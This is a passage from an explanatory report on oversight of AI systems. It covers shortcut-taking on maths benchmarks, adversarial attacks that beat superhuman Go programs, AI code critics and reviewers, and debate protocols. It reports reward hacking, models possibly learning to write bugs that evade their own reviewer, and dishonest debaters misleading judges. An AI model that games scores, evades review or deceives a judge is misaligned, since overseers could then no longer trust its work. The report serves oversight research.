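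Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly reported. That was true in the expert sample, where about 35% of solutions were hacked, but it may not hold where hacking is rarer. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacked and the panel made errors at the same rates, it would catch 61 hacks and wrongly flag 153 other solutions. The total of 214 would be more than twice the true number. The panel must raise fewer false alarms on easy problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of them. Its error rates evidently vary with the material, so a low reported hacking rate for a particular model could be too high or too low.

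Ren and colleagues found better evidence that the shortcuts inflated scores by changing the instructions. They told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline problems they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems. They mostly did not replace the shortcuts with proper derivations, which suggests that they could not. On competition mathematics, however, one version of the instructions raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had taken shortcuts on problems they could solve without them.

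Test writers can make shortcuts less useful by choosing answers that are hard to guess. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 16% of those on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names may be easier to guess and check than formulas, though they did not test this directly.

### Consistency checks when there is no answer key

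An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers to a set of questions may still know how those answers should relate to each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so the model should put Argentina's chance of surviving it at 50% or more. If it doesn't, the evaluator can tell that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong without knowing the correct probability of either outcome.

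In general, the evaluator needs a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. A model f is consistent if, for all questions x₁, …, xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In the example, P is the fact that a team cannot win the tournament without surviving the group stage, and Q requires the probability of surviving the group stage to be at least as high as the probability of winning. One set of answers that breaks this rule proves that the model made an error. Proving that a model never breaks it is usually much harder, for the same reason that it is hard to prove a program has no bugs.

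Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.70 that an event will happen and, when asked separately, 0.45 that it won't. The two should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.15. If the correct probability of the event is p, the first forecast is off by 0.70 − p and the second by 0.45 − (1 − p). Adding these errors gives

(0.70 − p) + (0.45 − 1 + p) = 0.15

for every value of p. Two errors that add up to 0.15 cannot both be smaller than 0.075, so at least one forecast is off by 0.075 or more. The check does not show which one, and the errors may be far larger. If the correct probability is 0.10, the first forecast is too high by 0.60 and the second too low by 0.45.

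A forecaster who knows nothing can pass this check by always answering 0.5. The same forecaster would fail if asked how likely each of three candidates is to get a job, because the probabilities would sum to 1.5. But someone equally ignorant who gave each candidate a third would pass that check too. More checks rule out more kinds of error, but no number of them can replace comparing the forecasts with what happens, which is possible once the events occur.

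Fluri and colleagues tried several such checks on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. For a pair of opposite questions, the violation is the distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, so the example above would score 0.15 and not count as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong violations | GPT-4: strong violations |
|---|---|---|
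| An event and its opposite should sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question should not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check used questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, a number that cannot fall. The fourth used the rule that P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both equal the probability that A and B both happen. To see how much of the inconsistency was random, Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

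Newer models have replaced both of these, so the rates are weak evidence about current forecasters. The difference between the checks may matter more. GPT-4 was far more consistent than its predecessor about simple opposites but only slightly better at Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks could keep finding errors as models improve.

They also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. The samples were small, so the rise may be due to chance, but the experiment gave no evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixes others. Training a model on a few checks could therefore teach it to pass those checks without making it more reliable elsewhere.

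Experts may disagree about the right legal decision even after the fact. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. These answers are clearly inconsistent, whoever deserves bail. Such violations were rarer than in forecasting, probably because each case had only a few facts and the model could follow a simple rule. Consistent decisions can still be unjust, since a judge who denied bail to everyone would also be consistent.

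A violation proves an error only if the rule holds. In a second legal experiment, the researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword facts in human rights cases, then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed, though they acknowledge that they may have missed some changes. If a new wording describes a slightly different event, a different answer may be correct.

### Searching for rare failures

Chess lets evaluators try consistency checks on a system that is far better than any human. People can see who wins a game, but they cannot reliably tell whether a top program has judged a position correctly. However, the rules guarantee that some positions are equal in value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after that move. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board does not change the position's value.

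Fluri and colleagues applied these rules to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Leela was usually consistent. When they rotated or mirrored 200,000 random positions without pawns, its ratings differed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of them, or about 180. Some failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move, which allowed White to force checkmate, it put Black's chance at 0%. When Leela examined eight times as many continuations, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

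Random sampling is a slow way to find faults this rare. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies, alters them slightly and repeats the process. With a stronger setting of Leela, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of those that the algorithm found. The positions it found show that the faults exist and give developers more examples to study. Because the algorithm selects for inconsistencies, the higher rates do not estimate how often Leela fails in normal play.

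A search for failures can cover whole games of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

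The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding early passes, then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

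The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which looked ahead enough to be much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary was not a good player in general, and human amateurs beat it.

People could learn the strategy too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used the same kind of attack to beat several top programs. Wang and colleagues did not show that a casual player could carry out the attack, but novices can easily learn to defend against it.

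KataGo could still beat professionals after the attack, but these losses show that a program this far above human level can make blunders that a novice could avoid. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, years of use by enthusiasts and professionals had not revealed the weakness. Anyone can confirm it from the record of a lost game, but finding it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

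KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the improved program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stronger defences would work. KataGo's December 2023 version had trained for much longer on ring positions, but a new adversary still won 65% of games against it. Another adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions prevented it from taking one back. This attack won 91% of games against the same version, though it worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead. The developers then added examples of both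 attacks to the training, but another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with a great deal of look-ahead.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the updated KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of look-ahead. To test whether KataGo's type of neural network caused the weakness, they built a Go program on a different type, and ring attacks beat that as well. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program mostly faces opponents that play as it does.

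To a human player, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against. An evaluator who tested the defended programs only with known attacks would have seen almost no losses and could easily have concluded that the weakness was gone. Tseng and colleagues had to start a fresh search after each defence to find out whether it was. The defences did increase the computing power that some attacks needed. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, the new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much when the look-ahead rose from 256 to 1,024 positions per move.

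## Using AI critics to find flaws

The weakness in KataGo took a long search to find but only one lost game to confirm. An evaluator can likewise leave the search for flaws to an AI *critic*, a model that reads another model's output and reports specific flaws. The evaluator then checks each report instead of the whole output.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open only files inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir". A critic pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. This flaw is easy to miss when reading the program but easy to confirm after reading the critic's report, because a path such as "/safedir-old/passwords" also begins with "/safedir".

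Using an AI critic works only if its report of a flaw is easier to judge than the work itself. A vague report, or one that relies on knowledge the evaluator lacks, may save no effort. If the critic reports nothing, the evaluator learns about as much as from a clean run of tests. How much that is depends on how often the critic catches important flaws.

### Self-critique and CriticGPT

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries, including their own. For example, one critique corrected a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading, and assisted reviewers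 found the intended flaw in these 50% more often.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had less obvious flaws. But a model could often judge whether a summary had a flaw better than it could describe the flaw. This gap showed no clear sign of closing as models grew, and the researchers concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. An evaluator can use a bare "yes, this is flawed" to decide which outputs to read closely, but it gives them nothing specific to check.

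Training a critic raises the same difficulty as training any other model, since someone has to judge whether its critiques are right. For CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by planting bugs:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor tries the bug on an existing critic and aims to keep only bugs that the critic misses at least once in three attempts.
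3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the code. This is fairly easy, because they know what the critiques should have caught.
4. The researchers use the rankings to train the critic by RLHF.

The researchers knew where the planted bugs were, so they could measure recall on them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely do better. The contractors tended to write short reviews, and some did not know the software libraries involved.

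These results do not show what share of the bugs that models produce by themselves CriticGPT catches, and estimating that takes other methods. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. The researchers also tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially. Second raters without critiques did so only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from raters who believed a false criticism.

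CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques. Critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include an invented one. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly the system favoured longer critiques, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

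When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions covered more of the serious problems than human reviews did, but no more than CriticGPT's critiques alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs than the unedited critiques. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they helped mainly by removing false reports.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not look at the rest of a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a successor that OpenAI built for everyday use. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's main code. It checks every pull request inside OpenAI, though it does not comment on all of them, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

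Earlier code review tools mostly checked only the lines that had changed. This is quick, but a change can look correct and still break something in another file, or seem to lack a safety check that another file contains. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository (all of a project's files) and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further.

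OpenAI chose to miss some real bugs to reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms, so it ends up catching nothing. Users can change the balance with written instructions, ranging from reporting only the most serious problems to reporting as many as possible.

By contrast, the checks OpenAI uses while training its models to write code are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less there because no developer has to read them. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one system for both jobs, partly because a model trained with an oversensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious code. False alarms can also do harm in training if they are concentrated on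 one kind of question, as in Yue and Vance's experiment with capital cities.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. How often authors change the code doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct but trivial comment or accept a wrong one. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined why developers leave comments from AI reviewers unresolved. The study covered about 54,700 comments on public projects, of which developers or others had marked roughly 71% as resolved. In a sample of 470 unresolved comments that developers had replied to, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the design was intentional.

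Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computation the reviewer needs. They collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many the new reviewer found with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. This supports Leike's view that evaluation can be easier than generation, at least for finding faults. But as they reduced the computation, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also leaves out any problem that the earlier reviewer missed, so the new reviewer's recall on all real problems could be much lower.

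### When a report is worth reading

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of showing a developer one report:

value = P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

Suppose that a correct report saves 60 minutes of later repairs, that any report takes 5 minutes to check, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. If 80% of reports are correct, the average value is

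0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes

If only 10% are correct, it is

0.1 × 60 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes

With these costs, reports are worth reading if more than about 21% of them are correct.

The time it takes to check a report can matter as much as precision. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. If every report took 60 minutes to check, the reports with 80% precision would result in a net loss of 14 minutes each. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also struggled to tell whether comments on other people's code were correct.

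If a correct report prevents ten hours of damage instead of one, even reports with only 10% precision save an average of 46 minutes each. An evaluator should therefore accept many more false alarms when looking for rare disasters than when looking for ordinary bugs. A company can use the formula to decide which reports to show, but it covers only the problems that the critic notices, so a critic with an excellent score could still miss most of the serious bugs.

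Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, describes a system in which several agents search for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though some incorrect findings may have gone unmarked.

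Anthropic later examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. According to its *When AI builds itself*, an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. The company's usual process had missed these bugs, so recall on all bugs may well be higher. Still, a tool whose users almost never call it wrong could have missed about two thirds of the bugs that caused these incidents.

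### Rare flaws and false alarms

Precision depends on both the critic and how common flaws are. Suppose a critic checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad. It flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are true, a precision of about 14%. The critic rarely flags a good output, but there are 99 times as many good outputs as bad ones. If 10% of the outputs were bad, the same critic would raise 800 true alarms and 450 false ones, for a precision of 64%.

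With the figures used above, the 575 alarms would each lose about 5 minutes on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision from 14% to 45%, and each alarm would then gain about 16 minutes on average. Perfect recall with the false-alarm rate still at 5% would raise precision only to 17%. When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms usually improves precision far more than catching a few more bad outputs.

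An evaluator who most wants to avoid missing bad outputs may still accept the 575 alarms, since checking them takes far less work than reading all 10,000 outputs. Only 0.2% of the outputs the critic does not flag are bad, compared with 1% of all outputs. But that 0.2% is 20 bad outputs that nobody will look at if people assume that unflagged outputs are good.

### Relying too much on the critic

Trębacz says some people at OpenAI have begun to assume that code is safe to deploy once the reviewer approves it. The company watches for this by tracking how often problems get past review, and Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes now need a bug fix later. This is encouraging, but the measure mostly covers bugs that someone eventually notices.

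Experiments on other tasks show how AI help can weaken human judgment. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Without help, groups of three people were right about as often as the AI model Claude Sonnet (62.5% vs. 65.3%), but they often made different mistakes. The groups were right 36.7% of the time on the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

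That figure fell to 20.6% when people could see up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at correcting the AI. The groups' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the help caused these changes. Reports of specific flaws might also have a different effect from the suggested answers used here.

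How much an AI helps people judge claims seems to depend on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on the 280 claims about which the fact-checker was least confident. People who saw only its search results and quotations from sources were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. They did better than unassisted people when the AI's verdict, which they didn't see, was right, and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

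A critic can report a flaw as a verdict or as evidence. "This function is insecure" is a verdict that the evaluator may simply accept, while a file name that gets past the check is evidence they can test. But even good evidence may stop helping as evaluators gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practiced raters, the quotations and search results no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate.

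### When author and reviewer are the same model

OpenAI's reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent that writes much of the code. If the model does not detect a certain kind of bug, it may write the bug and then approve it.

Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss 20% of bugs. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bugs. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss the same 20%, and the review catches nothing the author missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are close to this second case because they share training data and design. It also argues that a reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself, not with what the developer wanted.

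The evidence suggests that AI models can recognise most of the flaws in their own work but still miss a substantial share. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a formal method to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code had security holes, then asked the model that had written each piece to review it. The models flagged 70 of the 89, even though they had not avoided the holes while writing.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written work with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair. That model may have been a better reviewer, so this small study does not show how much of the improvement came from using a different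 model.

Ability mattered a great deal in an experiment reported in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both since replaced by newer models, each wrote programs for 116 problems. A reviewer then read each program, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

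| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own programs when it reviewed them, so self-review can help. But it made Claude's programs worse overall, fixing three that had failed and breaking 13 that had worked. Xiang and colleagues let the reviewer change the programs directly. An evaluator who checked each reported flaw before any change was made might have prevented some of these errors.

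A model might also defend its own work. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models for this. They offered each model a correction to its own draft that software had confirmed was valid, then offered the same correction to a fresh copy of the model that had not written the draft. The models that had written the drafts rejected valid corrections no more often than the fresh copies did. This suggests that shared blind spots are a bigger worry than models favoring their own text, at least on tasks with clear rules.

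Training could teach a model to write bugs that its own reviewer does not notice. OpenAI says it has no clean way to measure this, so it compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human code. The two rates are similar so far. A drop in Codex's rate would be hard to interpret, however, because it could mean that Codex was writing better code or that it was getting better at evading review. Planting known bugs in Codex's code could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers have also tried training critics directly against the models they criticise.

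### Whether companies use scalable oversight

OpenAI's reviewer is hard to reconcile with the October 2026 statement by Bodkin and colleagues that no leading AI company had documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. McAleese and colleagues had presented CriticGPT as a method of scalable oversight, and Trębacz introduced the deployed reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice". Ten months before the statement, OpenAI had described using the reviewer on every internal pull request, and seven months before it, Anthropic had described a similar system.

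Bodkin and colleagues may have meant more elaborate protocols, such as debate, since the progress they cite comes from research of that kind. Their statement fits the public evidence on those protocols, but it is too broad as a claim about AI critics.

Neither company has shown, though, that its reviewer lets people supervise work they could not otherwise judge. Most of the benefit they report could come from saving developers effort, because a developer with enough time might have found the same bugs. Anthropic describes one case that hints at a larger benefit. A one-line change looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem. A proper test would need tasks too hard for developers to judge and an independent way to find out which of the reviewer's reports were right.

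How critics are used in training is less clear. In 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to use critics to help people label ChatGPT's answers, but it has published little about the result. The training checks that Trębacz and colleagues describe are automated, so they are closer to RLAIF than to a critic that helps a person decide.

During 2026, people have also become less central to the everyday use of these systems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user, and say that it now covers most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI. In March, Anthropic said that approving a pull request was still a human decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a later account by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool. He wrote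 that Anthropic had reached a stage in which AI reviews the code and people step in only for exceptions, and that it was pushing toward the next, in which AI also starts most of the work. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, writing as roon, who says that staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has written: "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

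## Designing a debate between AI systems

A critic's report can also be hard to check. Some comments from OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, took an hour to confirm. A *debate* between two AI systems can help a weaker judge evaluate the work. The system that did the work answers the critic, the critic responds, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check.

### The protocol

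Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
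5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both systems train to win more often.

The reward is constant-sum, meaning that the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total. For example, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 pages of a supplier's records and wants to know whether the supplier broke its contract. The first system answers, "These 1,000 pages contain no breach." The second cites page 614, which records a delivery on May 9, eight days after the deadline. The first replies that an amendment on page 702 moved the deadline to May 15, and the second replies that the amendment covers a different product. The lawyer reads the two pages, sees that the second system is right, and declares it the winner. The lawyer does not need to read the other 998 pages, because one breach disproves the first system's claim.

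If the amendment had covered this delivery, the first system would have won, but the lawyer would have direct evidence only about page 614. To conclude that all 1,000 pages contain no breach, the lawyer would have to assume that the second system would have cited a real breach if there had been one. The constant-sum reward is meant to make this likely, since the second system gains nothing by ignoring a breach. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both seem honest, but the systems could then agree on the same lies.

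A debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. If the second system dropped its objection about page 614 and cited page 87 instead, it would lose, so it has to open with its best objection. It can win by refuting one of its opponent's points, even if it leaves the others unanswered. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, because both choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The judge must also be able to see the evidence, because if the lawyer could not open page 614, the systems could argue about its contents indefinitely.

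Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. After training, a user could take a system's answer without running a debate, and even during training, a model that predicts human verdicts could judge most of the debates.

### Why a weak judge could settle hard questions

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with a result from complexity theory about debates in which both sides play perfectly. Whether the claim is true in a given setting is a question for experiments.

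In this theory, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning a time limited by some fixed power of the question's size. It can answer questions in P alone and, if an AI system hands it a certificate, confirm the "yes" answers to questions in NP. A second system that is allowed to reply extends its reach again, to questions of the form "Is there a statement that the judge will accept whatever the opponent says next?" With more turns, the question becomes

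∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the statements, H is the judge's program, and 1 means that the first system wins. The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

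Board games show why this is possible. A computer might have to explore an astronomical number of games to work out from scratch who should win a turn-limited game of Go. But if two perfect players play one game, a novice can learn the answer by checking that they followed the rules and counting the score.

Counting primes works in a similar way. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose the first system claims 78,499, and the judge asks how many of them are below 500,000. The correct counts are 41,538 for the lower half and 36,960 for the upper half, so the first system has to give a wrong count for at least one half for the two to add up to 78,499. The second system points to that half, the first splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add the counts and check whether that one number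 is prime.

These arguments, which Irving and colleagues call "analogies only", depend on assumptions that real debates may not meet, such as that both systems play optimally. Training only approximates optimal play and could cycle between strategies. For example, two systems might become honest, stop being able to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a system that starts lying again. A system that is likely to lose may also try a misleading argument, since getting caught would leave it little worse off.

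The theory also assumes that the judge gets the final small step right. A person who already believes a false claim may reject a sound argument against it, and a dishonest system could steer the debate towards such beliefs, which would be a form of judge hacking. The kind of judge may also matter. In an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate made human judges more accurate but gave most of the AI judges no comparable benefit.

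Finally, the honest side must be able to find the flaw. In the prime-counting debate, the second system must compute the correct count for each half to tell which one to challenge. The theorem ensures this by assuming that both systems have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

### Errors that nobody can locate

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments with debates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about prime numbers.

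The product of two huge primes is not prime. A computer can establish this quickly with a test that does not reveal the factors, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one does, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge, the dishonest one divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats. If the honest debater picks a range without a factor, every later claim about that range is true and the dishonest debater wins.

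In this example, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate. Most real questions have no such test, so the judge sees only a long argument in which nobody can identify an error. Ruling against all such arguments would not help, since correct long arguments look the same. Failures are usually easier to demonstrate than their absence, but here the failure exists and nobody can produce a short certificate of it.

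### Writing out every step

One response is to forbid arguments that skip steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate in which the first system writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The second system points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The dishonest debater in the prime number example could no longer claim that an entire range contains no factor, because it would have to write out a division for every number in the range, and there are far too many.

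The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than the reasoning itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge does far less, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol also uses *cross-examination*, in which the judge or a debater questions a copy of a system, and that copy has not seen the earlier messages. A dishonest debater then has to keep its story consistent across copies that cannot communicate.

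People do not always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to uncertain judgements. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must exclude those with clear methodological flaws. For one study, the system estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would see such a flaw. If the other system objects, the judge asks human raters. The first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

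The reasoning then continues from a random draw with that probability. A dishonest system that controlled the draws could choose outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely conclusion. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. In the 2023 protocol, each system supplies a random number and the draw depends on the sum of the two, so neither system controls it.

This version requires the reasoning to be stable, meaning that if every estimated probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ, for some number K. When K is 2, errors of one percentage point change the result by less than two points, but when K is 1,000, errors of a tenth of a point could in principle reverse it. The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², so the method saves effort only when K is small compared with the length of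 the argument.

The main limitation is that someone must be able to write out the full argument in steps that people can check. An AI system may reach a correct conclusion in a way that nobody can break down into such steps. The original form of debate did not have this restriction, because debaters could refer to enormous computations and write out only the disputed part.

### Betting on the steps

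*Prover-estimator debate* allows arguments that skip steps. The first system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. The process repeats until a person can judge the subclaim directly.

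In the last round, the prover's reward is

reward = bet × (verdict − estimate)

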